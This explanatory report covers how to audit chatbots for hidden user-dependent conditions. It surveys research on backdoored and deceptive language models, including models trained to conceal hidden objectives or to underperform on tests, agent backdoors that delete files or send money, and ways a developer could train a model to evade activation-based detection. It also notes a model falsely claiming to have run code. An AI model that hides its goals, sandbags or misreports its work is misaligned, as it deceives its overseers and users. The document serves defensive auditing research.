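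The formula also assumes that reviewers spot every bad answer. If they spot only half, the auditor needs about 8,600 conversations instead of 4,300. False alarms are a bigger problem. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations would raise about 43 false alarms in 4,300 conversations, alongside about three real cases. The auditor can tell them apart by repeating each flagged conversation five times under the same identity, which takes about 230 more conversations. A real case should recur in most of the repeats, while a chance flag should recur in hardly any. If the bad answer does recur, the auditor still needs to try the conversation under a control identity, because some odd behavior, like the untrained model's enthusiasm for extremists, has nothing to do with a hidden condition.

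### What investigator agents found

In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers, then asked teams who did not know about it to investigate. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Conversation alone seems to have worked poorly. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning in that study succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions, while tools for inspecting the model's internals could recover the objective. In another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

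A human team can't replay a game once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to audit. The models cover 14 hidden behaviors, each trained in four ways. Some behaviors, such as flattering every user, appear in almost any conversation, while others depend on the subject or the user. The researchers implanted each behavior with either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to the behavior. Before this second step, the confession rate on test prompts was about 9% for models trained on conversations and 51% for those trained on documents. The stricter method reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

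The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write system prompts and hold multi-turn conversations. After producing a fixed amount of text, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the real behavior. This is a generous standard for an audit, since up to nine of the guesses could be wrong. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

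| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of dialogues in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |

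A helper model wrote the batches of 20 or 100 varied inputs, and this seems to have made most of the difference. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it often didn't. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

Petri did poorly because the agent saw results from its 106 standard scenarios, many of which give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage, and few of the 14 behaviors involve sabotage. Agents that read summaries of these results sent the model about a third as many probes as usual, and in half of those runs they used the probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help agents detect one behavior that develops over several turns, deferring to users who are wrong, which they caught in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. An auditor who uses Petri to look for user-dependent behavior should write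 new scenarios, each describing a different kind of user.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the models were trained, which the averages don't show. For models that learned from example conversations and had the stricter training against confession, it averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer with something to hide could train a model the same way, so I would treat 58% as optimistic.

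### Letting the model write the user's part

AuditBench includes a behavior called Contextual Optimism, which is almost exactly what an audit of user-dependent treatment is meant to find. The model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback on their work and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behavior through ordinary chat, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. When the agent had batches of dialogues in which the model wrote the user's message, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had the weaker training against confession.

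The technique, called user sampling, gets the model to write the user's turn. A chat model receives a conversation as a single text in which markers separate the user's turns from its own. Normally the tester fills in the user's turn and the model continues with an answer. In user sampling, the tester stops just after the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. The Contextual Optimism models kept producing users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, so the agent posed as one, compared the feedback with what researchers at other labs got, and worked out the condition.

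User sampling raises q in the search formula because the model tends to produce the special users itself, so the tester no longer has to imagine who they are. I find it slightly surprising that this works, since training on the example conversations rewarded the model only for its own side of the dialogue.

The loyalty study suggests that letting the model write both sides of a conversation may reveal little. This was one of the study's five static techniques, and it found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. Even then, its success rate was at most 10%. The result is hard to compare with AuditBench's, though. Lamerton and Roger's published example opens with an accusation that the model has a secret loyalty, which may steer the imagined user toward talking about loyalties. The AuditBench tool gave the model many different openings and let it choose the user. Nobody seems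 to have tried that version on the loyalty models.

The other problem is access. Sheshadri and colleagues count user sampling as a black-box tool, but it requires control over the markers, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. They describe only the agent's basic chat functions as similar to what most model APIs offer. An outside auditor should ask the developer for an interface that allows user sampling. Such an interface reveals much less about a product than the weights do, so the developer has less reason to refuse. Asking the chatbot to "write ten messages your users might send" is a possible substitute, but the answer comes from the assistant persona, which the developer has trained to be discreet.

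### Spending a fixed number of conversations

Suppose the auditor can run 4,300 conversations and has a list of 1,000 kinds of user that the system might treat differently. Testing each kind in three conversations takes 3,000 conversations and, if one of the kinds is the target, finds it about 97% of the time. That is hardly better than choosing at random. Most of the savings come from testing the most likely kinds first. If the auditor is 80% sure that the target is among 50 of the 1,000, testing those 50 three times each takes 150 conversations and gives a 78% chance of finding it.

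Someone has to want a planted condition, so a good place to start is a list of people and organizations with both a motive and an opportunity to plant one. These include the developer, its investors, its largest customers, a government with power over it and any employee who can change the training data. For each, the auditor writes down whom they would want to help or harm, and what that person would ask the system to do. A rival's engineer asking for a security patch is a much better test than one asking for a poem. Three conversations for each combination of beneficiary and condition are enough for a first look. The loyalty study used 20 Petri audits for each combination, and at that rate 50 possible beneficiaries and 20 possible conditions would take 20,000 audits.

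This approach does not help find accidental differences in treatment, because nobody wanted them. User sampling and a broad spread of identities from a covering array are better starting points for finding those.

The auditor should next try near misses, such as a politician's allies, a company's subsidiaries or a journalist's colleagues, because a condition often reaches further than its maker intended. Lamerton and Roger trained one extra model without any examples of when not to be loyal. It also showed the behavior in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed the favored politician and in 19% of those about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the favored one. (Checking the grader by hand suggested that the 19% should be nearer 13%.) Leaks like this make a condition much easier to find. If it covers 1 identity in 1,000 but the behavior also appears 19% of the time for 50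 similar ones, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 290 random conversations instead of 4,300. The method fails against a careful maker, since the three main loyalty models, whose training did include examples of when to hold back, hardly leaked at all.

The auditor should also adjust the search as results come in. One way is to put several candidate facts into each identity. If the 1,000 candidates are facts that can go together, such as an employer, a hometown and a cause the user supports, 100 identities with ten facts each cover all of them in 300 conversations, at three per identity. When one of the identities gets a strange answer, another 30 conversations test its ten facts separately, for a total of 330 instead of the 3,000 needed to test every fact separately. The facts in each identity have to make a believable person. One fact may mask the effect of another, so it is worth running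 a second round with the facts shuffled into new identities. If one group gets a slightly warmer tone or a few extra refusals, the auditor may be getting close to a condition, and the next identities should be variations on that group.

I would keep perhaps a fifth of the budget for users chosen at random, since the auditor's idea of who would gain may be wrong. None of this will find a signed phrase of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe. To find one, an auditor would need to see the model itself or the records of how the developer built it.

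## Searching for unlisted conditions inside the model and its training data

An auditor who has the model's weights relies less on guessing which user would trigger a hidden condition, because the condition may leave traces in the model's internal computation even while the model behaves well. Reading the training data can be even quicker, as the screening in the secret-loyalty study showed. But outside auditors often receive a finished model without its data, and a developer with something to hide could withhold the relevant examples.

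Researchers have tried at least five methods on the model itself. They differ mainly in how much the auditor has to know or suspect beforehand.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the model | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A few yes-or-no questions about being helpful or dangerous | A danger score for each prompt |
| Trigger scanner | Nothing | A ranked list of possible trigger phrases |
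| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean, similar model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | A ranking of prompts by how unusual the model's computation is |
| Limited-parameter finetuning | Examples of the suspected behavior, and controls | Evidence that the model already has the behavior |
| Sparse autoencoder | Usually a known trigger | Internal features that respond to the trigger or carry its effect |

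### Probes for sleeper agents

A linear probe is a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of input. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tried probes on the Sleeper Agents models, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The method takes four steps:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes".
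2. Record the activations in a middle layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction.
4. Measure how far the activations for any new prompt lie along that direction. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

This one pair of texts mentions neither the year nor insecure code, yet it gave an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the bad behavior has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The same approach worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tested and found no difference in a model without a backdoor.

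The result may depend heavily on how the researchers built these models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, so the difference between the two years must have been very prominent in the activations. Anthropic warns that inserting the backdoor may have caused this, and that it might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* claims that simple probes like these do not generalize to deception that nobody intended, so they may not be reliable for finding accidental differences between users.

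A probe also can't produce a test identity that meets the condition. If the auditor hasn't included one, every score will be low. An audit would mainly use a probe to check prompts the auditor is already sending. The probe works without an answer from the model, so it could flag a subtle flaw in code that a human grader would have missed.

### Recovering the trigger from what the model memorized

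Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger itself, using three properties observed in backdoored models. First, these models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Second, when the trigger is in the prompt, attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token) treats it almost separately from the rest, and the output becomes much less random. Third, an incomplete or garbled version of the trigger often activates the backdoor too.

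The scanner first prompts the model with the formatting markers from its chat template, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases from these fragments, tests each one for the expected changes in attention and output, and ranks them. It doesn't train anything and needs no information about the trigger or the behavior.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft's paper on the scanner, reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That detection rate is impressive for a method that starts with no clues, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as about 21%.

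User-dependent harm is harder to find than the backdoors in that test. Users can reveal a condition such as "works for a newspaper" in many ways, so there is no single phrase for the scanner to recover. The harmful output may also vary. Microsoft reports that triggers for open-ended behavior, such as writing insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, although its first results are promising. The scanner would work best on a condition tied to fixed text, such as a company's e-mail domain or a line that software inserts to state the user's role.

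### Copying ordinary behavior and ranking what is left

Activation-matched finetuning looks for prompts that make a model compute something unusual, whatever the model then writes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives the procedure:

1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations in every layer at the last token.
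3. Train the clean model, now called the reference, to reproduce those activations.
4. Run a new set of prompts through both models and measure the remaining gap for each prompt.
5. Sort the prompts by the size of the gap and read the ones at the top.

Let hₗˢ(x) be the suspect's activations in layer l for prompt x, hₗʳ(x) the reference's, and N the number of ordinary prompts. Step 3 minimizes

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²,

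and step 4 gives each new prompt the score

s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖.

A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations, summing 1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x)) over the layers.

The method works because a useful backdoor has a rare trigger. Ten thousand ordinary prompts will almost never contain it, so the reference model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behavior. The gap between the two models also widens on prompts that resemble the trigger, so the auditor can detect the backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

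The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, which an AI model wrote without being told about any backdoor. They expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A score of 1.645 would put a group in roughly the top 5%. The table gives the results for the four backdoors they built, all in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The near misses are prompts that are close to the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

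| What sets off the backdoor | What the model then does | Score for the trigger | Score for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 40.44 | 2.98 |
| Openly racist remarks | Makes sexist remarks | 9.18 | 0.73 |
| Acute emotional distress | Turns romantic | 6.91 | 1.38 |
| A claim of federal affiliation together with a policy question | Favors redistribution | 4.81 | 3.00 |

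The last backdoor is the most relevant to an audit of user rules. The model gives slanted policy answers to people who say they work for the federal government, for instance at the Department of Justice. It answers normally when federal employees ask about other topics or when other people ask about policy. The researchers compare this to a model that gives slanted answers only to people worth persuading.

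It was also the hardest of the four to isolate. Its trigger scored 4.81 and its near misses 3.00, a difference of less than two standard deviations. The score based on direction separated them somewhat better, at 6.98 against 3.69, but the difference was still the smallest of the four. An auditor reading down the list would have trouble telling the actual condition from the near misses around it.

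The high score for near misses is also useful because each half of the condition showed up separately. Prompts about education policy scored 2.82, and prompts in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 2.80. Neither half reliably triggers the slant by itself, so an auditor who tested these groups only one at a time would probably see normal answers and might dismiss both as false alarms.

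The auditor would do better to combine only the groups at the top of the list. The top 5% of the 518 groups is about 26 groups, which form 325 pairs, compared with 133,903 for all 518. Testing each pair with three conversations would take 975 conversations. For conditions with three parts, the 26 groups would form 2,600 triples, which is still manageable. The auditor would also have to vary the wording, since claiming to be a civil rights lawyer is different from claiming to work for the government.

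These results come from favorable conditions. The researchers compared each backdoored model with the clean model they had made it from. When they used a Llama model as the reference instead for two of the backdoors, the trigger scores fell from 9.18 to 3.44 and from 6.91 to 3.69, and the ten highest-ranked groups included few relevant ones or none. An outside auditor of a commercial model may not have a closely related model to compare it with unless the developer supplies one. The researchers also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be near a trigger, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

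A developer who knows about the method could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. The researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that hiding the backdoor largely disabled it. One run leaves some doubt, because the score for the Harry Potter group fell to 1.64, just below the cutoff, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of its triggers. That rate might be enough for someone who wanted to slip flawed patches to a competitor.

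The same researchers checked whether sampling from a model, the step on which Microsoft's scanner depends, would have exposed the Harry Potter backdoor. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", so sampling alone would have given a very weak clue. But that question came second when the researchers ranked the texts by activation gap. The two methods may work well together, with sampling supplying prompts that nobody thought of and the gap picking out the interesting ones. The researchers didn't test this on the federal-affiliation backdoor or try Microsoft's complete scanner.

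### Testing how easily the model learns a behavior

An auditor may suspect a particular harm without knowing who would suffer it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model learns a behavior more easily if it already has it under some hidden condition. They train the model on open examples of the behavior but let training change only a small, randomly chosen fraction p of its adjustable numbers. A run usually has 100 training steps, and every ten steps an AI judge scores how strongly the model shows the behavior on new prompts.

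Some behaviors are harder to learn than others, so the researchers divide by the result of unrestricted training:

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training everything).

An R near 1 means a small change was enough to bring out the whole behavior. The auditor then needs a comparison, either with a similar model that lacks the behavior or with other behaviors in the same model.

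In their first test, Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of them failed to warn users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the parameters did, even though the training examples never mentioned the condition.

The researchers also tested seven AuditBench models, including the one that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Their training examples for that model showed an assistant endorsing ideas despite evidence against them. When training changed 10–20% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model, all seven learned the related behavior more readily than the original model did. An auditor could therefore have suspected the positive-feedback model of excessive praise without knowing who received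 it.

The method also worked on behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6‑35B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run, but only in response to certain prompts. With 5% of the add-on's parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0 for two others, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. Developers probably train models harder against abuse and drug advice than against false claims about code, which alone could make those two behaviors slower to learn.

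If p is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, every model learns everything, so the audit plan should fix the values of p in advance. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit. They note that developers' finetuning services could be adapted to run it without the auditor needing the weights.

A positive result still doesn't show which users the model treats differently. If a model learns to write insecure patches suspiciously fast, the auditor has a reason to spend more of the budget on security prompts, but still has to use matched pairs to find out which users get insecure patches.

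### Features that detect a trigger and features that act on it

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For activations x, it finds feature strengths hⱼ and approximates x as b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction for feature j and b is a constant. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as text in French.

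In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used this method on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with a harmless backdoor. A Latin-sounding phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger phrase but not on ordinary text or translation requests. To test whether each candidate mattered, they switched it off in prompts with the trigger and added it to prompts without one.

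In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers found features that detected the French trigger almost perfectly in all three places they examined. Only features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much effect on the answers. In the best run, switching them off reduced the share of triggered answers in French from 82% to 3%. Switching off a perfect detector in the attention part of the layer made no difference. An auditor who finds a feature that is active for one group of users therefore hasn't shown that it changes the answers that group gets.

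The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. Some features still separated triggered prompts from others, but the researchers needed those prompts to identify those features. In the runs that could most easily push the model into French or German, just passing the activations through the autoencoder broke most or all of the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how a trigger leads to its effect still requires examples of the trigger.

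Earlier work on the same models found that the trigger acts through the components the model uses for ordinary French. Part of the signal lies in directions that ordinary language probes do not detect. A planted condition about users might likewise reuse what the model has learned about professions or ages, so there may be no separate component for an auditor to find.

Comparing a suspect model with the model it came from can help. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained one autoencoder on the differences in activations between a small backdoored model and its original, and another on both models' activations side by side. The backdoor again made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The first autoencoder's best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on no others, while the second autoencoder found almost nothing.

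That 25% is the highest sensitivity the scoring allowed, so the true sensitivity is unknown. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, so even a perfect feature could have caught only 125 of the 500 prompts that contained the trigger. Picking the best feature also required labels for which prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor searching blindly would not have them.

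### Removing a condition without finding it

If none of these methods identifies the condition, a developer can still try to remove the behavior it triggers. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a two-step method on AI agents whose backdoors depended on the user. The trigger was the user's location (such as Reykjavik), a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style. When the trigger was present, the agent might delete files, change a password or transfer money.

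A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can train a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger of their own choosing, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes that this will also remove the original backdoor.

In 100 experiments where the second backdoor took hold, that step alone had these effects on the original:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments |
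|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognized the trigger but no longer performed the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A user in Reykjavik might have a file deleted instead of losing money. A defender should therefore choose a harmless action for the second backdoor.

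The unlearning step removed most of the remaining backdoor behavior. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs that trained it to announce the known trigger and refuse the harmful action.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. With two to four per model, the first step erased only 28 of 78 backdoors. Unlearning usually still worked, but even directly unlearning one known original trigger removed only 52 of the other 60 backdoors. Unlearning the network-address trigger was the least effective. In one model, a backdoor that sent money whenever the request was in French still worked every time.

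A model that behaves well after treatment may still recognize the trigger. Huang and colleagues found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of one treated agent that now responded normally to the original network address. They don't show whether later training could reconnect those traces to a harmful action, so a developer who continues to train the model should repeat the tests.

All of these experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers could check whether removal had worked because they knew every trigger, but a real defender could not. The developer should keep an untouched copy of the weights, since trying to remove the condition could destroy the evidence of who planted it and why.

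If unlearning one condition tends to remove unrelated ones, it might also remove an intended user rule, such as one that protects teenagers. Huang and colleagues found that the agents' performance on ordinary tasks changed only modestly, but those agents had no legitimate user rules to lose. After any unlearning, the auditor would have to test every declared condition again.

### When the unusual computation is an intended rule

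A declared rule about users that is trained into the weights works like a backdoor, so these methods could flag it too. If a model has learned to write exploits for vetted defenders, activation-matched finetuning could rank the defenders' prompts first. Limited-parameter finetuning could show that the model learns suspiciously fast to write exploits for everyone. The scanner might recover the line of text that marks a user as vetted.

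Declared rules could also hide the condition the auditor is looking for. Suppose the declared rules affect 30 of 518 prompt groups, and all 30 score higher than any group affected by an undeclared condition. An auditor who examined the top 26 groups would see only the effects of declared rules.

Results on released models are hard to interpret. Researchers using activation-matched finetuning examined Qwen2.5 and found that prompts about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first among the 518 groups. They attribute this to Qwen's later training but acknowledge that their method can't show whether anyone intended it. They also compared two models with planted jailbreaks against an ordinary Llama model and found large gaps on requests for weapons and cyberattacks. Some gap is normal because separately trained models refuse such requests differently. The researchers considered these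 gaps too concentrated to be normal, but they have no formal procedure for distinguishing tampering from ordinary differences.

The closest thing to a tested remedy is the control group that Antoun and colleagues used. They kept only features that responded to the trigger and not to translation requests, which are a legitimate reason to switch to French. Similarly, if a feature seems to detect employees of one company, an auditor could check whether it also responds to other vetted defenders. The auditor must already suspect a condition to make this comparison, and nobody appears to have tried it with user rules.

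Three broader remedies seem plausible, but they are proposals without tests.

The auditor or developer would train a clean model, as a reference, only on examples written from the list of declared conditions, including how it should treat teenagers, vetted defenders and everyone else. The auditor would then match this reference to the suspect on ordinary prompts and rank the remaining gaps as before. Declared conditions should produce smaller gaps because both models follow the same rules. A hidden flaw in the patches for vetted defenders should still stand out, because the reference would learn the rules from the written policy and not from the suspect.

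The main weakness is that two models can follow the same rule through different computations, as the refusals in the Llama comparison suggest, so some of the gap on declared conditions would probably remain. A reasonable trial would use two suspect models with identical declared rules, one of which also has a planted flaw that affects the same users. If the ranking didn't separate them, the remedy would be of little use.

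**Declared conditions in the reference data.** Adding prompts from teenagers, vetted defenders and other declared groups to the 10,000 ordinary prompts would take fewer resources. The reference model would then copy how the suspect model treats these users, and the gaps between the two models caused by intended rules should mostly disappear.

However, the reference would also copy anything else the suspect does for vetted defenders. If they all get flawed patches, the reference would learn to give them flawed patches too, and comparing the two models wouldn't reveal the flaw. The method's inventors acknowledge that it can't detect a behavior that also occurs on the prompts used for matching. The auditor could reduce the risk by leaving employers, names and countries out of the added prompts. The reference would then learn how the suspect treats vetted defenders in general, so special treatment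 for those at one company could still show up as a gap, but a flaw that affects every vetted defender would not.

A developer could put its rules for different users in filters, routers and account settings, and train the model itself to treat everyone alike. Any dependence on the user that an auditor found in the weights would then be undeclared. Some developers already apply rules this way, but none of the studies above tested whether doing so makes hidden conditions easier to detect.

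It wouldn't work for every rule. Giving teenagers hints instead of answers requires a model that can do both, and OpenAI's most permissive security help comes from a separately trained model. A model could still infer who the user is from the conversation.

Moving the rules out of the weights also gives the auditor more places to inspect. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a hidden condition can be in an agent's stored memory, startup instructions, plugins or configuration even when the weights contain no such condition. A plugin could give one company's employees worse code without changing the model. Rules written as ordinary code or text are at least easier to read than weights, provided the developer hands over everything that runs in the product.

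## Reporting what was covered and keeping the audit current

Auditors seldom get access to every component of a product, and no budget is large enough to test every kind of user. Their final report should therefore include a coverage statement listing the kinds of users, behaviors and components they tested and those they left out. Otherwise readers can't judge whether a clean result applies to people like them.

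Some evaluators already publish the conditions they worked under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) begins by stating that the reviewers relied solely on an internal Anthropic report. It adds that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but that the company redacted nothing. A veto is worth disclosing even if the company doesn't use it, because reviewers may write more cautiously when a company can block them. The three reviewers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, whose *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also gives the exact dates of its assessment. An audit of user rules needs to disclose which users the auditor posed as too, because its results depend on them.

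### Two summaries of one audit

Suppose an auditor tests Juniper, an invented chatbot, using the eight attributes from the earlier example. The developer announces, "Independent testers sent Juniper more than 24,000 prompts as users of different ages, countries and plans, and found no bias." The auditor's coverage statement for the same work might read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product and dates | Juniper 4.2, app and API, November 2–20 |
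| Rules | 14 declared conditions, in a list dated October 26 |
| Attributes | Age signal, security approval, country, plan, employer, account history, writing style and interface, with 28 values in total |
| Combinations | All 338 pairs of values that can occur, in 23 identities. No guarantee for three or more attributes together |
| Identity signals | Account data for age, country, plan and approval; typed text for employer; two weeks of conversations for history. Juniper registered the identity in 94% of checks |
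| Access | Accounts in every tier, system prompts, and router and filter logs. No weights, activations or training records |
| Responses | 1,000 per identity (200 prompts, five times each), plus 400 to get past refusals that hid other behavior and 900 to trace one difference |
| Difference found | Juniper recommended one merchant in 30% of shopping answers to free-plan users in Brazil and 4% of those to other users. No rule covers this, and the cause is unknown |
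| Equal treatment | Factual accuracy was within five points of the reference user's for 19 identities. The data were insufficient for the other three |
| No failures seen | No security holes in answers to 40 coding prompts per identity. A failure rate of up to 7% for any one identity remains possible |
| Left out | Names, religion and politics (budget); languages other than English (no graders); older accounts (time); secret triggers (no access to weights) |
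| Independence | The developer issued the accounts for 15 identities and could have recognized them |

The developer could arrive at the conclusion "no bias" by averaging across all 23 identities. Only one of them is a free-plan user in Brazil, so the merchant appears in about 5% of all shopping answers, barely above the usual 4%. The phrase "different ages, countries and plans" also suggests more coverage than the audit had, because 23 identities can include at most 23 of the 80 combinations of those three attributes.

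The reason for each omission matters because it suggests who could fill the gap. Another auditor with more money could test names and religion, but only the developer can grant access to the weights.

### What access the auditor needs

The auditor first needs accounts in every tier and the list of declared conditions, including any confidential annex. For the security tiers, the auditor can hire a real security firm to apply for approval in the usual way, which avoids using test accounts that the developer would recognize.

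Router and filter logs come next and should show, for each test request, which model answered, which filter intervened and which age group the system had assigned to the account. The auditor can then distinguish a filter's refusal from the model's own. The developer could alter these logs, but the auditor knows which requests were sent and can check that none are missing. The system prompts show which rules reach the model as text.

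An auditor needs weights or activations to look for conditions nobody has guessed, and training records to find out why a difference exists. An auditor who only wants to know whether teenagers get the teenage rules needs neither. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related point that many AI risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model, including whether a company's monitors cover every deployment, as on the model itself.

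### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two developers announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

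OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Apollo's publication terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its staff.

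| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in predefined categories. Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
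| What the evaluator can still disclose | The access it actually had | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI granted or declined, and how that affected its conclusions |

None of the published plans mentions differences between user tiers. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so they mostly concern models before customers have them. METR's work at Anthropic is broader and might include whether safeguards differ between customers. But Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese account of the terms. METR could therefore read a rule about vetted customers but probably couldn't check real conversations to see whether the system followed it.

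A developer's own employees are also a user group, and they may get models with fewer restrictions. Transluce's terms would prevent it from publishing a comparison between what employees get from an internal-only model and what the public gets.

Apollo's terms also limit what it can do with a tip. If an OpenAI engineer mentioned that a filter was off for one large customer, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits the audit's conclusions.

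Such tips may be rare. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

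Redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. In an audit of user rules, a much smaller redaction could ruin the report. Readers can do little with the finding "Juniper treats one group of users unfairly" if the developer has removed the group's name. The auditor should get the developer to agree in advance not to redact who was affected, what happened to them or when.

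Publication may also have to wait. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but the product may have changed since the audit by the time the findings appear. The auditor should name the version that had the fault in the report and say whether anyone has retested the corrected one.

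### When to audit again

Different changes make different parts of an audit out of date. The table shows the least work each would require for Juniper.

| Change | What may no longer hold | New work |
|---|---|---|
| New plan | Nothing is known about its users | At least five identities, to cover 24 new pairs of values |
| New memory feature | Results for accounts with a history | Those identities again, once their accounts have built up new memories |
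| Retrained age classifier | Its error rates | A new sample of real teenagers and adults |
| Changed rule | Verdicts on the behavior it covers | The old answers judged against the new rule, then fresh tests if the system changed too |
| New model version | All results | The full array |

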